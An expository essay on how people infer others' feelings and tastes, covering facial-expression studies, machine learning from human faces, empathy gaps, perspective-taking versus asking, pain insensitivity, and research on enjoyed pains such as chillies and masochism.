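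Across the experiments, the predictions from Bayes' rule correlated with participants' ratings at 0.95 or above. This shows that people's inferences from faces agree with what other people assume about faces, but not that those assumptions are true. Wu and colleagues made most of Grace's expressions by blending photographs, on the principle that people look pleased when they get what they want and surprised when they were wrong. In one version an actor performed the reactions instead. Grace was fictional, so nobody could check the inferences against what she really wanted. If every observer shared Ann's 5 per cent figure, the model would fit their ratings just as well, even though they would all be wrong about Ben.

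Expressions can also teach an observer about tastes she doesn't share. In *People learn other's preferences on a latent feature space using emotion expressions*, 96 participants showed 89 pictures of cars to an artificial agent programmed with a particular person's preferences. The agent's face expressed its likes and dislikes to some participants and showed nothing to others. Participants then predicted its reaction to 23 cars they hadn't shown it, and were right 74 per cent of the time. They had used its expressions to sort cars into liked and disliked, and applied the pattern to new ones.

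This can avoid projection, because the observer learns the target's response function from the target's reactions rather than her own. But the programmers had made sure that a happy face meant liking, whereas Ann would be learning from labels that are often wrong. If she counted every grimace as a dislike, she would rank the hottest dishes lowest in her detailed account of Ben's tastes, and would confidently advise him against the new curry he would most enjoy.

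### Faces under control, and faces about something else

The same expression can mean opposite things after different events. Gratch and de Melo describe an experiment in which people repeatedly played a game against computer-generated characters. In each round, a player could cooperate or exploit the other. Every character copied the participant's previous move. Some characters smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the participant, while others did the reverse. Participants cooperated more with the first kind. Both kinds smiled and chose their moves by the same rule, so participants were judging what the characters had smiled at.

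A follow-up study replaced the faces with text. Instead of looking regretful, a character would write that it disliked the outcome and blamed itself. The effect on cooperation was the same, which suggests that participants cared about the appraisal rather than the face. People tend to trust faces more than words because words are easy to fake, but Gratch and de Melo caution that people can also fake the smiles that observers regard as especially genuine.

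People often have a reason to hide their emotions. When pairs of people played a game over a video link in which they could cooperate or exploit each other, a player's smiles predicted that he would cooperate, and his opponent was then more likely to exploit him. Showing emotion can also weaken a buyer's position if it lets a dealer see how much he wants a rug. Faking emotion has risks too. Gratch and de Melo cite research in which negotiators who faked anger ended up worse off.

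Politeness weakens the evidence in a similar way. Suppose Ben is eating at the cook's table, where guests smile 90 per cent of the time if they like the food and 80 per cent of the time if they don't. If the chance that he likes it is 50 per cent to begin with, a smile raises it only to 53 per cent. The absence of a smile is stronger evidence, lowering it to 33 per cent. Customs about showing emotion also vary between cultures, and an observer who doesn't know the local custom can't estimate these percentages.

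Sometimes an observer can see that an emotion is sincere but not what it is about. *What Do You Care About* (Luo, Dastani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot whose user is upset after dropping a cup of coffee. The user may care about the coffee or the cup. If he later drops an empty cup and isn't upset, the robot can conclude that he cared about the coffee. The paper proposes that an artificial agent collect such observations as arguments for and against each possibility, and revise its conclusion when a new observation conflicts with an old one.

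Ann could try this with Ben. If he grimaces at the hot curry but not at a mild one with the same ingredients, she can rule out the lamb and the coriander and conclude that he is reacting to the heat. She still won't know whether he minds it, because the method of Luo and colleagues assumes the observer already knows whether the emotion is joy or distress and finds only its object. The method also doesn't measure how much the user cares about his coffee.

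### Learning the link from known cases

Ann went wrong by assuming how feelings show on a face. She could have learned this by seeing enough faces whose meaning she already knew. Two early machine-learning systems learned it this way. In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) had a program choose grips for picking up simulated objects while a camera filmed the user, who pressed a button whenever the program behaved wrongly. From these presses, the program learned which positions of his eyebrows and mouth tended to come before disapproval, and it learned to keep changing grips until he looked satisfied. In a test where every object was new, he pressed the button an average of 137.4 times over 15 objects, compared with 623.6 times for a program that could not use his face.

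The program learned from this user's own presses, so he could probably have trained it just as well by frowning at every correct grip. Someone observing Ben likewise needs to be able to learn what Ben's own expressions mean. However, the result comes from one practised user whom Veeriah and colleagues had asked to make clear, repeatable expressions, while Ben isn't trying to make himself understood.

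In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed the spontaneous reactions of 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined the viewers' pay. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Nobody asked the viewers to teach it or to react. A neural network then learned to predict from their faces and head movements which of the three events had just occurred.

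Cui and colleagues knew what the viewers wanted, unlike in the story of Grace, because they tied the viewers' pay to the taxi's earnings. On recordings held back from training, the network ranked the three events by value significantly better than random guessing. The task is hard for people. Six of the researchers tried it using the viewers' reactions, with the identity of the events hidden. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average result of guessing, their mean score was 0.21, and only the best of them, who scored 0.57, did reliably better than chance. When ten new people watched a taxi that adjusted its driving to their facial expressions, it earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions.

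The network learned to read everyone's reactions in the same way, and Cui and colleagues warn that it may work badly for people unlike those in its training data. They expect it would work better if trained on a particular person. They also note that someone who knows the system is watching could fake his reactions to manipulate it, and that it ignores changes in what people expect. A viewer who has seen the taxi hit four parked cars may hardly react to the fifth, although it costs her as much as the first.

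## How accurately people predict one another's feelings

The psychologist William Ickes scores an observer's guesses about what another person, the target, thought and felt by comparing them with the target's own account. He films two people talking. Each then watches the recording, stops it wherever she remembers having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. An observer watches the same recording with the same stops and writes down what she thinks the target was thinking or feeling. Judges rate how well the two accounts match, and psychologists call the result empathic accuracy. Jamil Zaki, Niall Bolger and Kevin Ochsner instead have the target watch a film of herself and rate from moment to moment how good or bad she felt. The observer does the same for how she thinks the target felt, and the score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

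A correlation shows whether an observer's guesses rise and fall with the target's feelings, but it does not detect a constant error. Suppose Ben rates four dishes +2, +6, +4 and +8, and Ann guesses −6, −2, −4 and 0. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though every guess is eight points too low and Ann thinks Ben enjoyed none of the dishes. An observer with unusual tastes can easily produce this pattern by projecting them onto others, and detecting it requires measuring the size of the errors.

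In a review of earlier work in *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) note that people generally do better than chance on tests of what others think and feel, but far from perfectly. Friends tend to score higher than strangers, but even people who have known each other for a long time make many mistakes. In one of the 2018 experiments, members of couples who had been together for ten years on average predicted how strongly their partners would agree with 20 statements of opinion. Among participants given no special instructions, the predictions correlated at 0.50 with the partners' answers. These participants predicted about five of the 20 answers exactly on a seven-point scale, compared with about three expected from random guessing.

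Having been through the same thing as the other person may not help either. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, describe a study by Sara Hodges and others in which observers tried to infer what was going through new mothers' minds during an interview. Compared with pregnant observers who had never had a child, observers who had recently given birth felt more concern for the new mothers and thought they understood them better, but were no more accurate. A mother can project her own experience of birth onto another woman, whose experience may have been quite different.

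### Predicting oneself first

Van Boven and colleagues propose a dual judgement model of how people predict the reactions of someone in a different emotional situation from their own. In this model, people first predict how they would react in that situation themselves, then adjust the prediction for any differences they see between themselves and the other person.

In the notation used earlier, *h*ₐ(*s*) is how Ann would really respond to Ben's situation and *h*ᵦ(*s*) is how Ben responds. Let *g* be Ann's forecast of her own response and *a* her adjustment. She predicts *g* + *a* for Ben, and her error is

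*g* + *a* − *h*ᵦ(*s*) = [*g* − *h*ₐ(*s*)] + [*a* − (*h*ᵦ(*s*) − *h*ₐ(*s*))].

The first bracket is Ann's error about herself, and the second is how far her adjustment misses the true difference between the two people. In pure projection, *a* is zero. Ann has tasted the curry, so she can be fairly sure about *g*, but she would be less sure if she had to predict how it would taste to her after a day without food.

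People often mispredict one another's feelings. Van Boven and colleagues review evidence that people who are calm, fed and comfortable underestimate how much hunger, fear or craving would change what they want, and that people in such a state underestimate how different they would be without it. Psychologists call these errors empathy gaps, although both concern a person's own future or imagined self. If people predict others by first predicting themselves, they should make the same errors about other people.

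Van Boven and Loewenstein tested whether people's own thirst affects their predictions of what others feel. They asked people at a university gym to read about three hikers lost without food or water, and to say whether hunger or thirst would bother the hikers more. Of those who answered before exercising, 57 per cent said thirst, compared with 88 per cent of those who answered afterwards, when they were hot and thirsty. The figures for what would bother the participants themselves in the hikers' place were almost the same, at 61 and 92 per cent. Because the hikers weren't real, the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth, but whether a reader had just exercised had no bearing on how thirsty the hikers would be.

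A statistical analysis suggested that thirst affected participants' predictions about the hikers only by changing their predictions about themselves, as the model implies. But the same people answered both sets of questions and may simply have kept their answers consistent. In another study of stranded hikers, 79 per cent of participants mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place without being prompted by a rating scale, which is better evidence that people do this. People also do it when they could never be in the target's situation. Men said they had imagined themselves as a woman whose son nearly died at birth, and women as a man with testicular cancer, though less than participants of the target's own sex did. About half of all participants recalled an experience they considered similar, such as a bout of flu or an unfair grade.

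People don't always use their own feelings to predict someone else's. Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people who were either indoors or outside in the Michigan cold about a hiker lost in winter. Participants who were cold themselves thought more about the cold when they judged the hiker, but their own temperature made no difference if his politics were opposed to theirs. Political views don't affect how quickly a person freezes, so these participants had stopped using themselves as a model for an irrelevant reason.

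The researchers tested predictions about embarrassment against behaviour by offering some participants $5 to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience, and asking others in the room only to imagine the offer. Only 8 per cent of those with the real offer accepted. Of those who imagined it, 31 per cent thought they would accept, and they put the chance that another person facing the real offer would accept at 36 per cent. They therefore overestimated their own willingness to dance almost as much as other people's.

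Participants with the real offer could feel their own reluctance, but they still overestimated the chance that another person would dance, putting it at 31 per cent. They thought others were less easily embarrassed than they were, and adjusted their estimates upward. If they had projected their own feelings onto others, they would have been right on average, so the error came entirely from the adjustment.

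Owners and buyers each misjudge how much the other values an object. People usually demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, partly because losing it hurts more than gaining it pleases. Van Boven and colleagues gave coffee mugs to randomly chosen participants. Owners wanted at least $5.78 on average, while the others would pay at most $1.69. Buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.18, and owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.30, so both groups expected a difference but underestimated it.

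A later experiment with 76 students used chocolate bars and highlighter pens, and also asked participants what their own price would be if the roles were reversed. Because chance decided who owned the chocolate, the real owners' average price is a fair estimate of what the buyers would have asked as owners, and the same holds the other way round. This makes it possible to separate the two steps:

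| Chocolate bar | Forecast of own price in the other role | Guess at the other group's price | The other group's actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | $1.13 | $1.11 | $2.52 |
| Owners | $1.70 | $2.23 | $1.06 |

The buyers underestimated the owners' asking price by $1.41, almost entirely because they misjudged what they would do as owners, expecting to ask only $1.13. The owners overestimated what the buyers would pay by $1.17. They misjudged what they themselves would pay as buyers by 64 cents, and the other 53 cents came from assuming that other people would pay more for the chocolate than they would themselves. The gaps were smaller for highlighters, which people are less likely to be attached to.

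People can also misjudge others' feelings because they know a situation too well. In a study that Van Boven and colleagues describe, people who copied out a joke five times found it less funny than people who copied it once, and expected others to find it less funny on first hearing it. Similarly, Ben has eaten chillies since childhood, so if he cooks for Ann, he may make the opposite mistake to hers and serve her something that he no longer notices is hot.

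### Trying harder, and asking

Ann might hope to do better by trying hard to see the meal from Ben's point of view, and most people would advise her to. When Eyal and colleagues described eight tests of social judgement to 336 people, about two thirds predicted that participants would score higher if told to imagine themselves in the other person's position.

Eyal and colleagues ran 25 experiments to test whether imagining being another person helps people judge what that person thinks and feels. In the first 15, participants judged strangers on standard tests, such as naming the emotion in a photograph of a face or posture, telling real smiles from fake ones, and spotting lies. In the next nine, they predicted what a partner, a friend or a stranger thought or liked, including their taste in films, jokes and activities. Each experiment compared people told to imagine being the other person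 with people given no such instructions. Those given the instructions reported trying harder to take the other's perspective, but across all 25 experiments they scored 0.23 standard deviations lower on accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). The drop was small and showed up reliably in only a few of the individual experiments, so it is safer to conclude that perspective-taking did not help than that it reduced accuracy.

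This is compatible with earlier experiments in which perspective-taking made people less self-centred, an effect that Eyal and colleagues also found. On a puzzle about where a girl would look for a violin that her sister had moved while she was out, perspective-takers were less inclined to assume she knew what they knew. But projecting less makes an observer more accurate only if she replaces her own view with a better guess. Many earlier studies chose buyers and sellers, or Republicans and Democrats, because their views were known to differ, so moving away from one's own opinion was likely to bring a guess closer to the other person's. When two people mostly agree, the same adjustment is as likely to be in the wrong direction.

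The task also required the comparison group to try to work out what the other person thought. The experiments therefore tested whether additional imagining helps people who are already paying attention. They don't show that an observer who never considers the other person's point of view would do just as well.

The last experiment, with 104 couples, compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner questions. Some participants spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements of opinion. All of them then predicted their partner's ratings of the statements on a scale from −3 to +3.

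| Average per participant | No instructions | Imagining the partner's day | Asking about all 20 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of error, in points | 1.46 | 1.71 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with partner's answers | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Predictions exactly right | 4.9 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Predictions believed exactly right | 12.6 | 13.5 | 14.8 |

Eyal and colleagues also recorded how much the partners' opinions differed. In the group with no instructions, the average difference was 1.77 points, so participants who gave their own opinions as their predictions would have been wrong by that much on average. The group's actual average error was 1.46, so these participants were using some knowledge of their partners. Those who imagined the partner's day had an average error of 1.71. If the couples in the two groups were equally alike, that is scarcely better than they would have done by giving their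 own opinions.

Participants who asked about half the statements improved only on that half, because the questionnaire's items had little to do with one another. The test also favored asking, since it judged accuracy by the partner's own answers to the same statements a few minutes later. A partner who misdescribed her feelings the same way both times would still count as well understood. Within those limits, the result is what one would expect from Ann's case, where she learns more about Ben's palate by asking him but not by imagining his day.

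The last row of the table is more surprising. Those who had asked gave about twice as many correct answers as the rest, but they believed they had done only slightly better and rated their confidence no higher. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a later review of how people judge other minds, also concludes that asking is the most widely effective method, but that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works.

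People can also misjudge how well projection works. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Haotian Zhou and others in which participants guessed how someone had reacted to emotional pictures. Some watched a film of the person's face, and others looked at the pictures themselves. Those who saw the pictures were far more accurate, but participants greatly overestimated what they could learn from faces. Seeing the pictures helps because observers can use their own reactions as a guide, and most people react to such pictures in similar ways.

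### Borrowing someone else's experience

If Ann asks Ben whether he will enjoy a dish he has never eaten, he can only predict his response, and he can make the same errors she can. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people in Ben's position ask someone who has just had the experience, such as another diner who has just eaten the dish.

In the first of two experiments in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) had female students predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 women and eight men took part. Before meeting a man, each woman saw either his photograph and a profile he had written, or another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. She made her prediction and then saw the other material, so all the women knew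 the same things before their dates. Predictions based on the other woman's report were off by half as much as those based on the photograph and profile. In the second experiment, which involved an evaluation by a peer, people again predicted their reactions more accurately from a stranger's reaction than from a description of the event.

The women did not expect this. According to Time, 84 per cent still thought the photograph and profile would be the better guide.

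In the dual judgement model, the report removes the first error, because the other woman has already been on the date and doesn't have to forecast. It leaves the second, because her tastes may be different, but in this experiment that difference evidently mattered less than the mistakes people make when they imagine a date from a profile. The report may have looked more accurate than it was, because every woman had read it by the time she met the man, and it may have influenced how much she liked him. The sample was also small, with 25 predictions.

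Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, found a similar benefit for health conditions. In five studies, they asked people how happy they would be with a particular condition, and told some of them how happy others with it were. This information improved the forecasts, but people gave it too little weight, especially if they also had a description of the condition. They imagined that they would feel differently from the people who had it. Learning about more people did not change this. Such scepticism would be sensible for Ann, who is an outlier, but not for most people.

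Gilbert's method has limits that matter for a dish like the curry. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) mentions that the report has to be recent and that it is a poor guide where people's responses vary widely. Using another diner's rating as the prediction for Ben is also a kind of projection, with the diner's response function in place of Ann's, so it too does worse than guessing the average if the diner's and Ben's ratings correlate below 0.5. With a correlation of 0.9 and the variance of 16 assumed earlier, the mean squared error would be only 3.2. Ben should ask someone with tastes like his, and Ann should ask the same kind of person if she wants to know what to order for him.

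### Judging a pain one has never felt

Pain is hard to judge by these methods because the observer is usually not in pain. The dual judgement model gives two reasons to expect a doctor to underestimate a patient's pain. She is comfortable when she makes the judgement, and if pain is like the joke that people copied five times, seeing it every day will have dulled her sense of how bad it is for someone new to it. Some distance may be necessary, since doctors who constantly felt their patients' distress could not make the decisions their job requires, according to McGill University's educational site on the brain. But doctors still need an accurate estimate of pain to decide how much relief to give.

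A few people are born unable to feel pain. If observers could judge pain only by imagining it in themselves, as Smith thought, these people should have no idea how much an injury hurts somebody else. To test this, the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues studied them in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) and again in 2009 with brain scans.

The patients' judgements of other people's pain depended on emotional cues. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, a study of people who feel pain when they watch others being hurt, summarises earlier findings that the patients greatly underestimated the pain when a scene contained no such cues. Projection predicts this, because someone who feels nothing from a burn, and has only the burn to go on, will guess that the victim feels little. The dependence on cues suggests that the patients could draw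 on what they had learned about pain from other people's faces and cries, even though they had no pain of their own to compare it with.

The brain scans are harder to interpret because accounts of them differ. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, reports that in both patients and ordinary observers, watching someone in pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which are associated with the unpleasantness of pain. The study of vicarious pain reports that the patients had less activity in regions related to empathy. Both could be true if the regions responded in both groups but more weakly in the patients. The Psychologist reports that, among the patients only, those with higher scores on an empathy questionnaire had more activity in midline regions involved in taking another's perspective. Danziger and colleagues suggested that the patients were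 using perspective-taking to make up for being unable to simulate the sensation.

Cognition and Culture's *Is resonance the cement of society?* takes this as evidence against theories on which people understand each other by automatically reproducing one another's feelings. It does count against the claim that people can understand each other only in this way. Zaki (2014), in *Empathy: A Motivated Account*, treats sharing a feeling and inferring it as separate processes that can each contribute to accuracy. On that account, the patients would have lost part of the first process and would rely more on the second. A defender of Smith could reply that the patients still know fear, grief and nausea, and can draw on these to imagine how distressing an injury is. The anterior insula result fits that reply. A patient might also learn to rate the pain of a burn as 8 out of 10 without knowing what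 that pain feels like, as a person born blind can learn that the sky is blue.

Among people who do feel pain, their own sensitivity seems to have some effect on how they see other people's pain. The study of vicarious pain found that those who feel pain on seeing an injury have lower pain thresholds than those who don't. This could be projection, with people judging others by what would hurt themselves, or some third factor could make certain people more sensitive to both their own pain and other people's. An experiment that changed sensitivity directly found no effect. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, 45 participants had a placebo gel rubbed into the right hand, which made pain there feel milder. They then looked at photographs of painful things happening to other people's hands. They rated injuries to right and left hands as equally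 painful, and their brain scans showed no difference either. Apparently, how their own hand feels at the moment doesn't affect how people judge pain in someone else's. They may rely instead on their memory of what such injuries usually feel like, which the gel would not change.

Marco Loggia, a pain researcher who commented on the 2009 study in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, asked how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. The patients' case suggests that such an observer can judge the pain fairly well if the sufferer shows or describes it, but will underestimate it if she doesn't. Ann has never enjoyed a burning mouth, so she has no memory of that pleasure to draw on. She is in a worse position than the patients in one respect. They had too little reaction of their own to a burn, but her strong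 dislike of the sensation misleads her about people who enjoy it.

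## Masochism and other enjoyed pains

On LessWrong, gwern used the example of a masochist when he doubted that empathy could tell him what everyone values. Suppose that Ann's friend Dana sometimes asks a partner to whip her. Ann imagines herself in Dana's place and pictures misery. If Dana enjoys being whipped, Ann has mistaken a pleasure for a pain, as she did with Ben's curry.

Klein (2014), in *The Penumbral Theory of Masochistic Pleasure*, calls an experience a masochistic pleasure when a person finds it both painful and pleasant, and pleasant because of the pain. His examples include wiggling a loose tooth, deep-tissue massage, very hot chillies, marathons, tattoos and dwelling on one's anger, as well as sexual masochism. He thinks most people have felt such a pleasure. He notes that people who call themselves masochists typically like only very specific pains in very specific circumstances,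 so someone who enjoys being whipped may still dread the dentist.

### Pain, unpleasantness and attitude

Whether someone likes pain can be a question about the sensation, how unpleasant it is, or their attitude to the whole experience, and the answers can differ. The philosopher R. M. Hare observed that most people can draw the point of a needle gently across their skin, distinctly feel pain, and not dislike it. Sensation and unpleasantness separate more sharply in pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients can feel and identify a painful stimulus but react to it with far less emotion than other people do. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, a review of brain-lesion studies, counts about 30 reported cases.

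Unpleasantness can also occur without bodily pain, as with grief, hunger or loud noise. A person can welcome a pain and still find it just as unpleasant. Klein imagines waking from an operation and being pleased that his leg hurts, because the alternative was amputation.

### Three accounts of Dana's evening

On one account, the pain itself is pleasant to Dana. In Klein's version, she feels a bodily pain as painful and feels that painfulness as pleasant. Klein sees no contradiction in this, because different features of the pain make it painful and pleasant, much as a single object can push and pull someone at the same time.

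Painfulness is rarely pleasant, but Klein argues that people enjoy it in these cases because the pain is almost too much to bear. He calls this zone the penumbra. People with a loose tooth push it until the pain is nearly too much, back off, and then push again. A popular manual on BDSM (bondage and discipline, dominance and submission, sadism and masochism) advises beginners to make each stroke hard enough that the recipient gasps but does not withdraw. Klein compares the pleasure to relief, which also depends on particular features of a pain, such as whether it is fading.

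Being near the limit of what one can bear isn't enough to make an experience pleasant. A visitor to a grim historical museum may be near hers and enjoy none of it. Klein thinks the person must also have a reason to find it pleasant to be near the limit. The experience may be new to her, she may value the self-control it takes to stay there, she may trust the person who keeps her there, or she may feel that she is learning to bear more.

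Another account is that the pain is unpleasant but belongs to a pleasant whole. In *Horror and Hedonic Ambivalence*, Strohl (2012) discusses people who enjoy films that scare and disgust them. He holds that the painful aspects make "an active contribution to the pleasant character" of the complex experience (quoted in *The Paradox of Tragedy*). Pain can also be part of an experience someone likes without adding to the pleasure. Klein, for example, likes an arty cinema with uncomfortable seats and wouldn't want them replaced, because they suit the place, but he takes no pleasure in the discomfort.

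Klein finds Strohl's account similar to his own. He disagrees with people who think the pleasant thing is always some larger situation. He often eats hot chillies alone, just for the burn, and pressing on a loose tooth doesn't seem to serve any further end. He also thinks these people confuse what a person enjoys with why she enjoys it. He likes his statue of a camel partly for its defiant pose, but the thing he likes is the statue. Similarly, Dana may enjoy the pain because she trusts her partner, even though the trust isn't what she enjoys. The distinction is fine enough that Dana might not be able to say whether she enjoys the pain itself or an evening that the pain improves.

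In the psychologist Paul Rozin's theory of benign masochism, much of the pleasure also comes from outside the sensation. Rozin, Guillot and colleagues (2013), in *Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism*, propose that the body mistakes the burn of a chilli for a threat, and that a person enjoys realising that her body has been fooled and she is safe. This may explain why nobody seems to like nausea, since it usually means that something really is wrong and it is hard to be sure that it is harmless.

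Finally, Dana may find the pain unpleasant but want it for something else. In Livy's history of Rome, Mucius Scaevola thrusts his hand into a flame to intimidate the Etruscans. He does it for glory and does not enjoy it. Dana might want the mild euphoria from the endorphins that the body releases in response to some pains. She might also want to prove that she is tough, or to stop thinking about herself. *Gaining the Upper Hand?* (Vetterlein, Kirrinnis and colleagues, 2026) describes Roy Baumeister's theory that masochism helps people stop thinking about themselves by shifting their attention to bodily sensations in the present.

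Klein accepts that some people put up with pain in this way. But he argues that such a person would usually be happy to reach her goal without it, whereas some people pay sex workers more for a whipping than they would pay for sex. This test is less decisive than it looks, because some goals can't be reached without pain. Scaevola, for example, would not have impressed anybody if the flame hadn't hurt. If Dana wants to prove that she can bear a whipping, she too will insist on being whipped, even though she doesn't enjoy it.

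There is no reason to expect one explanation of enjoyed pain to fit everybody. A LessWrong post on masochism raised the question of whether people who notice it in themselves should try to correct it. Clarisse Thorn, a BDSM educator, replied that people do things for different reasons, so the answer may depend on the person. Another participant liked spicy food for its intensity and got no satisfaction from overcoming resistance to it, but thought such satisfaction explained much of the appeal of endurance sports.

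### What choices leave open

All three accounts predict that Dana will choose the whip over a quiet evening at home, so the whipping has the same decision utility on all three. They differ about its experienced utility. On the scale from −10 to +10, the hour might rate +5 if the pain is pleasant. If the pain is an unpleasant part of a pleasant whole, a single stroke might rate −4 and the hour still rate +5. If she only wants to have proved something, the hour might rate −6, and whatever makes it worthwhile comes later or is not a feeling at all. A friend who cared only about how Dana felt during the hour would be happy for her in the first two cases and sorry for her in the third.

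The accounts also make different predictions about what she would want if the circumstances changed.

| Change | The pain is pleasant (Klein's version) | The pain is part of a pleasant whole | The pain is wanted for something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug removes the unpleasantness but leaves the sensation | She loses what she enjoyed | The evening loses something that made it pleasant | She is glad, unless her goal was to endure something unpleasant |
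| She can have the euphoria or the closeness without the whip | She still wants the whip | She still wants the whip | She gives up the whip |
| She shuts her hand in a door | She hates it, unless she has some reason to enjoy being near her limit | She hates it | She hates it |

None of these changes would distinguish Klein's view from Strohl's, but the first two would show whether Dana enjoys the pain or merely uses it. A different drug, one that blocks the body's natural opioids, might be less informative. David Pearce, also writing on LessWrong, claims that masochists would stop enjoying pain if they took such a drug, but he cites no test of this. Even if he is right, the opioids could be producing a separate euphoria, or they could be what makes the pain itself pleasant.

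### Masochists in the laboratory

Experiments have come closest to testing the last row of the table. Defrin and colleagues (2015), in *Attitudes and emotions towards pain and sensitivity to painful stimuli*, compared 17 people who regularly engaged in masochistic behaviour with 17 who did not. The masochists found everyday pain as intense and as unpleasant as the others did, but also reported some pleasure from it. *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior*, a later review, says that practitioners get no pleasure from pains such as a broken limb. Both papers agree that such pains are as bad for masochists as for anyone else, so Ann should not expect Dana to mind a toothache any less than other people do.

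Defrin and colleagues also found that the masochists could take more pressure before they felt pain, and that those who held sessions more often could take more. Practice may have dulled their sensitivity, or less sensitive people may be more likely to take up masochism. Pollok and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Effects of Painful and Non-Painful Stimulation on Tactile Processing*, likewise found higher pain thresholds in masochists. Two other studies, which used lasers, heat, cold and electric shocks, found no difference. All these studies had small samples, and pressure and lasers act on different receptors.

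The masochists in the study by Defrin and colleagues reported more pleasure in their sessions when the pain was more intense, so reduced sensitivity to pain probably doesn't explain the pleasure.

One of the studies that found no difference in thresholds also tested the effect of context. Kamping, Andoh and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of pain in masochists*, applied laser pulses to the hands of 16 masochists and 16 controls, adjusting the laser so that each person felt distinct but tolerable pain. Some pulses came with pictures of masochistic scenes, which the masochists found pleasant and the controls found unpleasant. Participants rated the pain from 0 to 10.

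| Average rating | Masochists | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity, no picture | 2.42 | 2.95 |
| Intensity, masochistic picture | 2.18 | 3.52 |
| Unpleasantness, no picture | 2.23 | 2.69 |
| Unpleasantness, masochistic picture | 1.59 | 3.24 |

Without pictures, the masochists and controls did not differ reliably. With masochistic pictures, the masochists reported less pain than the controls, which Kamping and colleagues describe as a reduction of pain in masochists. The gap in unpleasantness grew from 0.46 to 1.65, but nearly half of that growth came from a rise in the controls' ratings. The pictures seem to have made the pain worse for them.

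Baudic, Poindessous-Jazat and Bouhassira (2022), in *Pain and masochistic behaviour*, found a similar pattern in a reflex, which participants can't easily adjust to suit the experimenter. They gave 15 masochistic men and 15 controls electric shocks near the ankle and measured how strongly a thigh muscle contracted. Masochistic pictures weakened the reflex in the masochists and lowered their ratings of pain and unpleasantness, but didn't weaken the reflex in the controls. Erotic pictures weakened the reflex in both groups. Pleasant pictures seem to reduce pain in everyone, so the masochists may be unusual only in which pictures they like.

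These results show that context can make a pain less bad for a masochist, but not that it makes the pain good. Participants in both experiments were asked how unpleasant the pain was, but not how pleasant it was. The pain was also too mild to test Klein's theory. Baudic and colleagues used a current 20 per cent above the level that triggers the reflex, or about 10 milliamps for the average masochist, who could tolerate about 16.

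Context can make pain pleasant even for people who aren't masochists. Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of context*, gave 16 healthy volunteers moderate pain. The volunteers disliked it when the alternative was no worse, but rated the same pain as pleasant when the alternative was intense pain. If Ann had been a volunteer, she might have enjoyed the moderate pain too, but as an escape from something worse, which is not how Dana experiences her Fridays.

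Other evidence suggests that some people want pain for what it does for them. Vetterlein and colleagues surveyed 617 people, then compared 214 who had a sadomasochistic sexual preference with 214 who did not, matched by age and sex. Of those with the preference, 47 per cent had chronic pain, compared with 29 per cent of those without. Those with the preference were also more likely to see pain as a challenge. The researchers suggest that some people with chronic pain may use sadomasochism to cope with it, but a single survey can't show whether the pain or the preference came first.

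### Chillies, sad songs and roller coasters

More than two billion adults enjoy the burn of chilli, so Ben's case is not unusual. Rozin and colleagues asked 243 students and 147 people recruited online to rate how much they liked 29 experiences that are unpleasant at first, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as anything).

| Experience | Average liking | Share rating it above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Thrill rides | 56.5 | 64% |
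| Feeling exhausted after exertion | 55.2 | 58% |
| Spicy food | 55.0 | 64% |
| Sad music | 47.6 | 55% |
| Stinky cheese | 20.2 | 18% |
| Flashes of cold pain, as in a cold shower | 16.8 | 12% |

The averages don't show how much people disagreed. Ratings tended to cluster at the two ends of the scale, with many people strongly liking an experience and many strongly disliking it. An observer who projects their own ratings onto others will therefore often be wrong by most of the length of the scale. Always guessing the average also works badly, since few people are near it.

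Liking one of these experiences is also only weak evidence of liking another. Rozin and colleagues sorted them into eight groups, including sadness, fear, disgust, pain and the burn of spicy food. People who scored high on one group tended to score higher on the others, but the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.47. Liking for the burn was not strongly related to liking for other kinds of pain. If Ann finds out that Ben loves chillies, she has learned little about whether he would enjoy a painful massage.

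People also liked their own bodily reactions, such as a pounding heart on a frightening ride, or sweating and watering eyes from eating spicy food. The signs that convinced Ann that Ben was suffering may be part of what he enjoys. Similarly, among people who like sad films, those who feel more distress for the characters tend to enjoy the films more.

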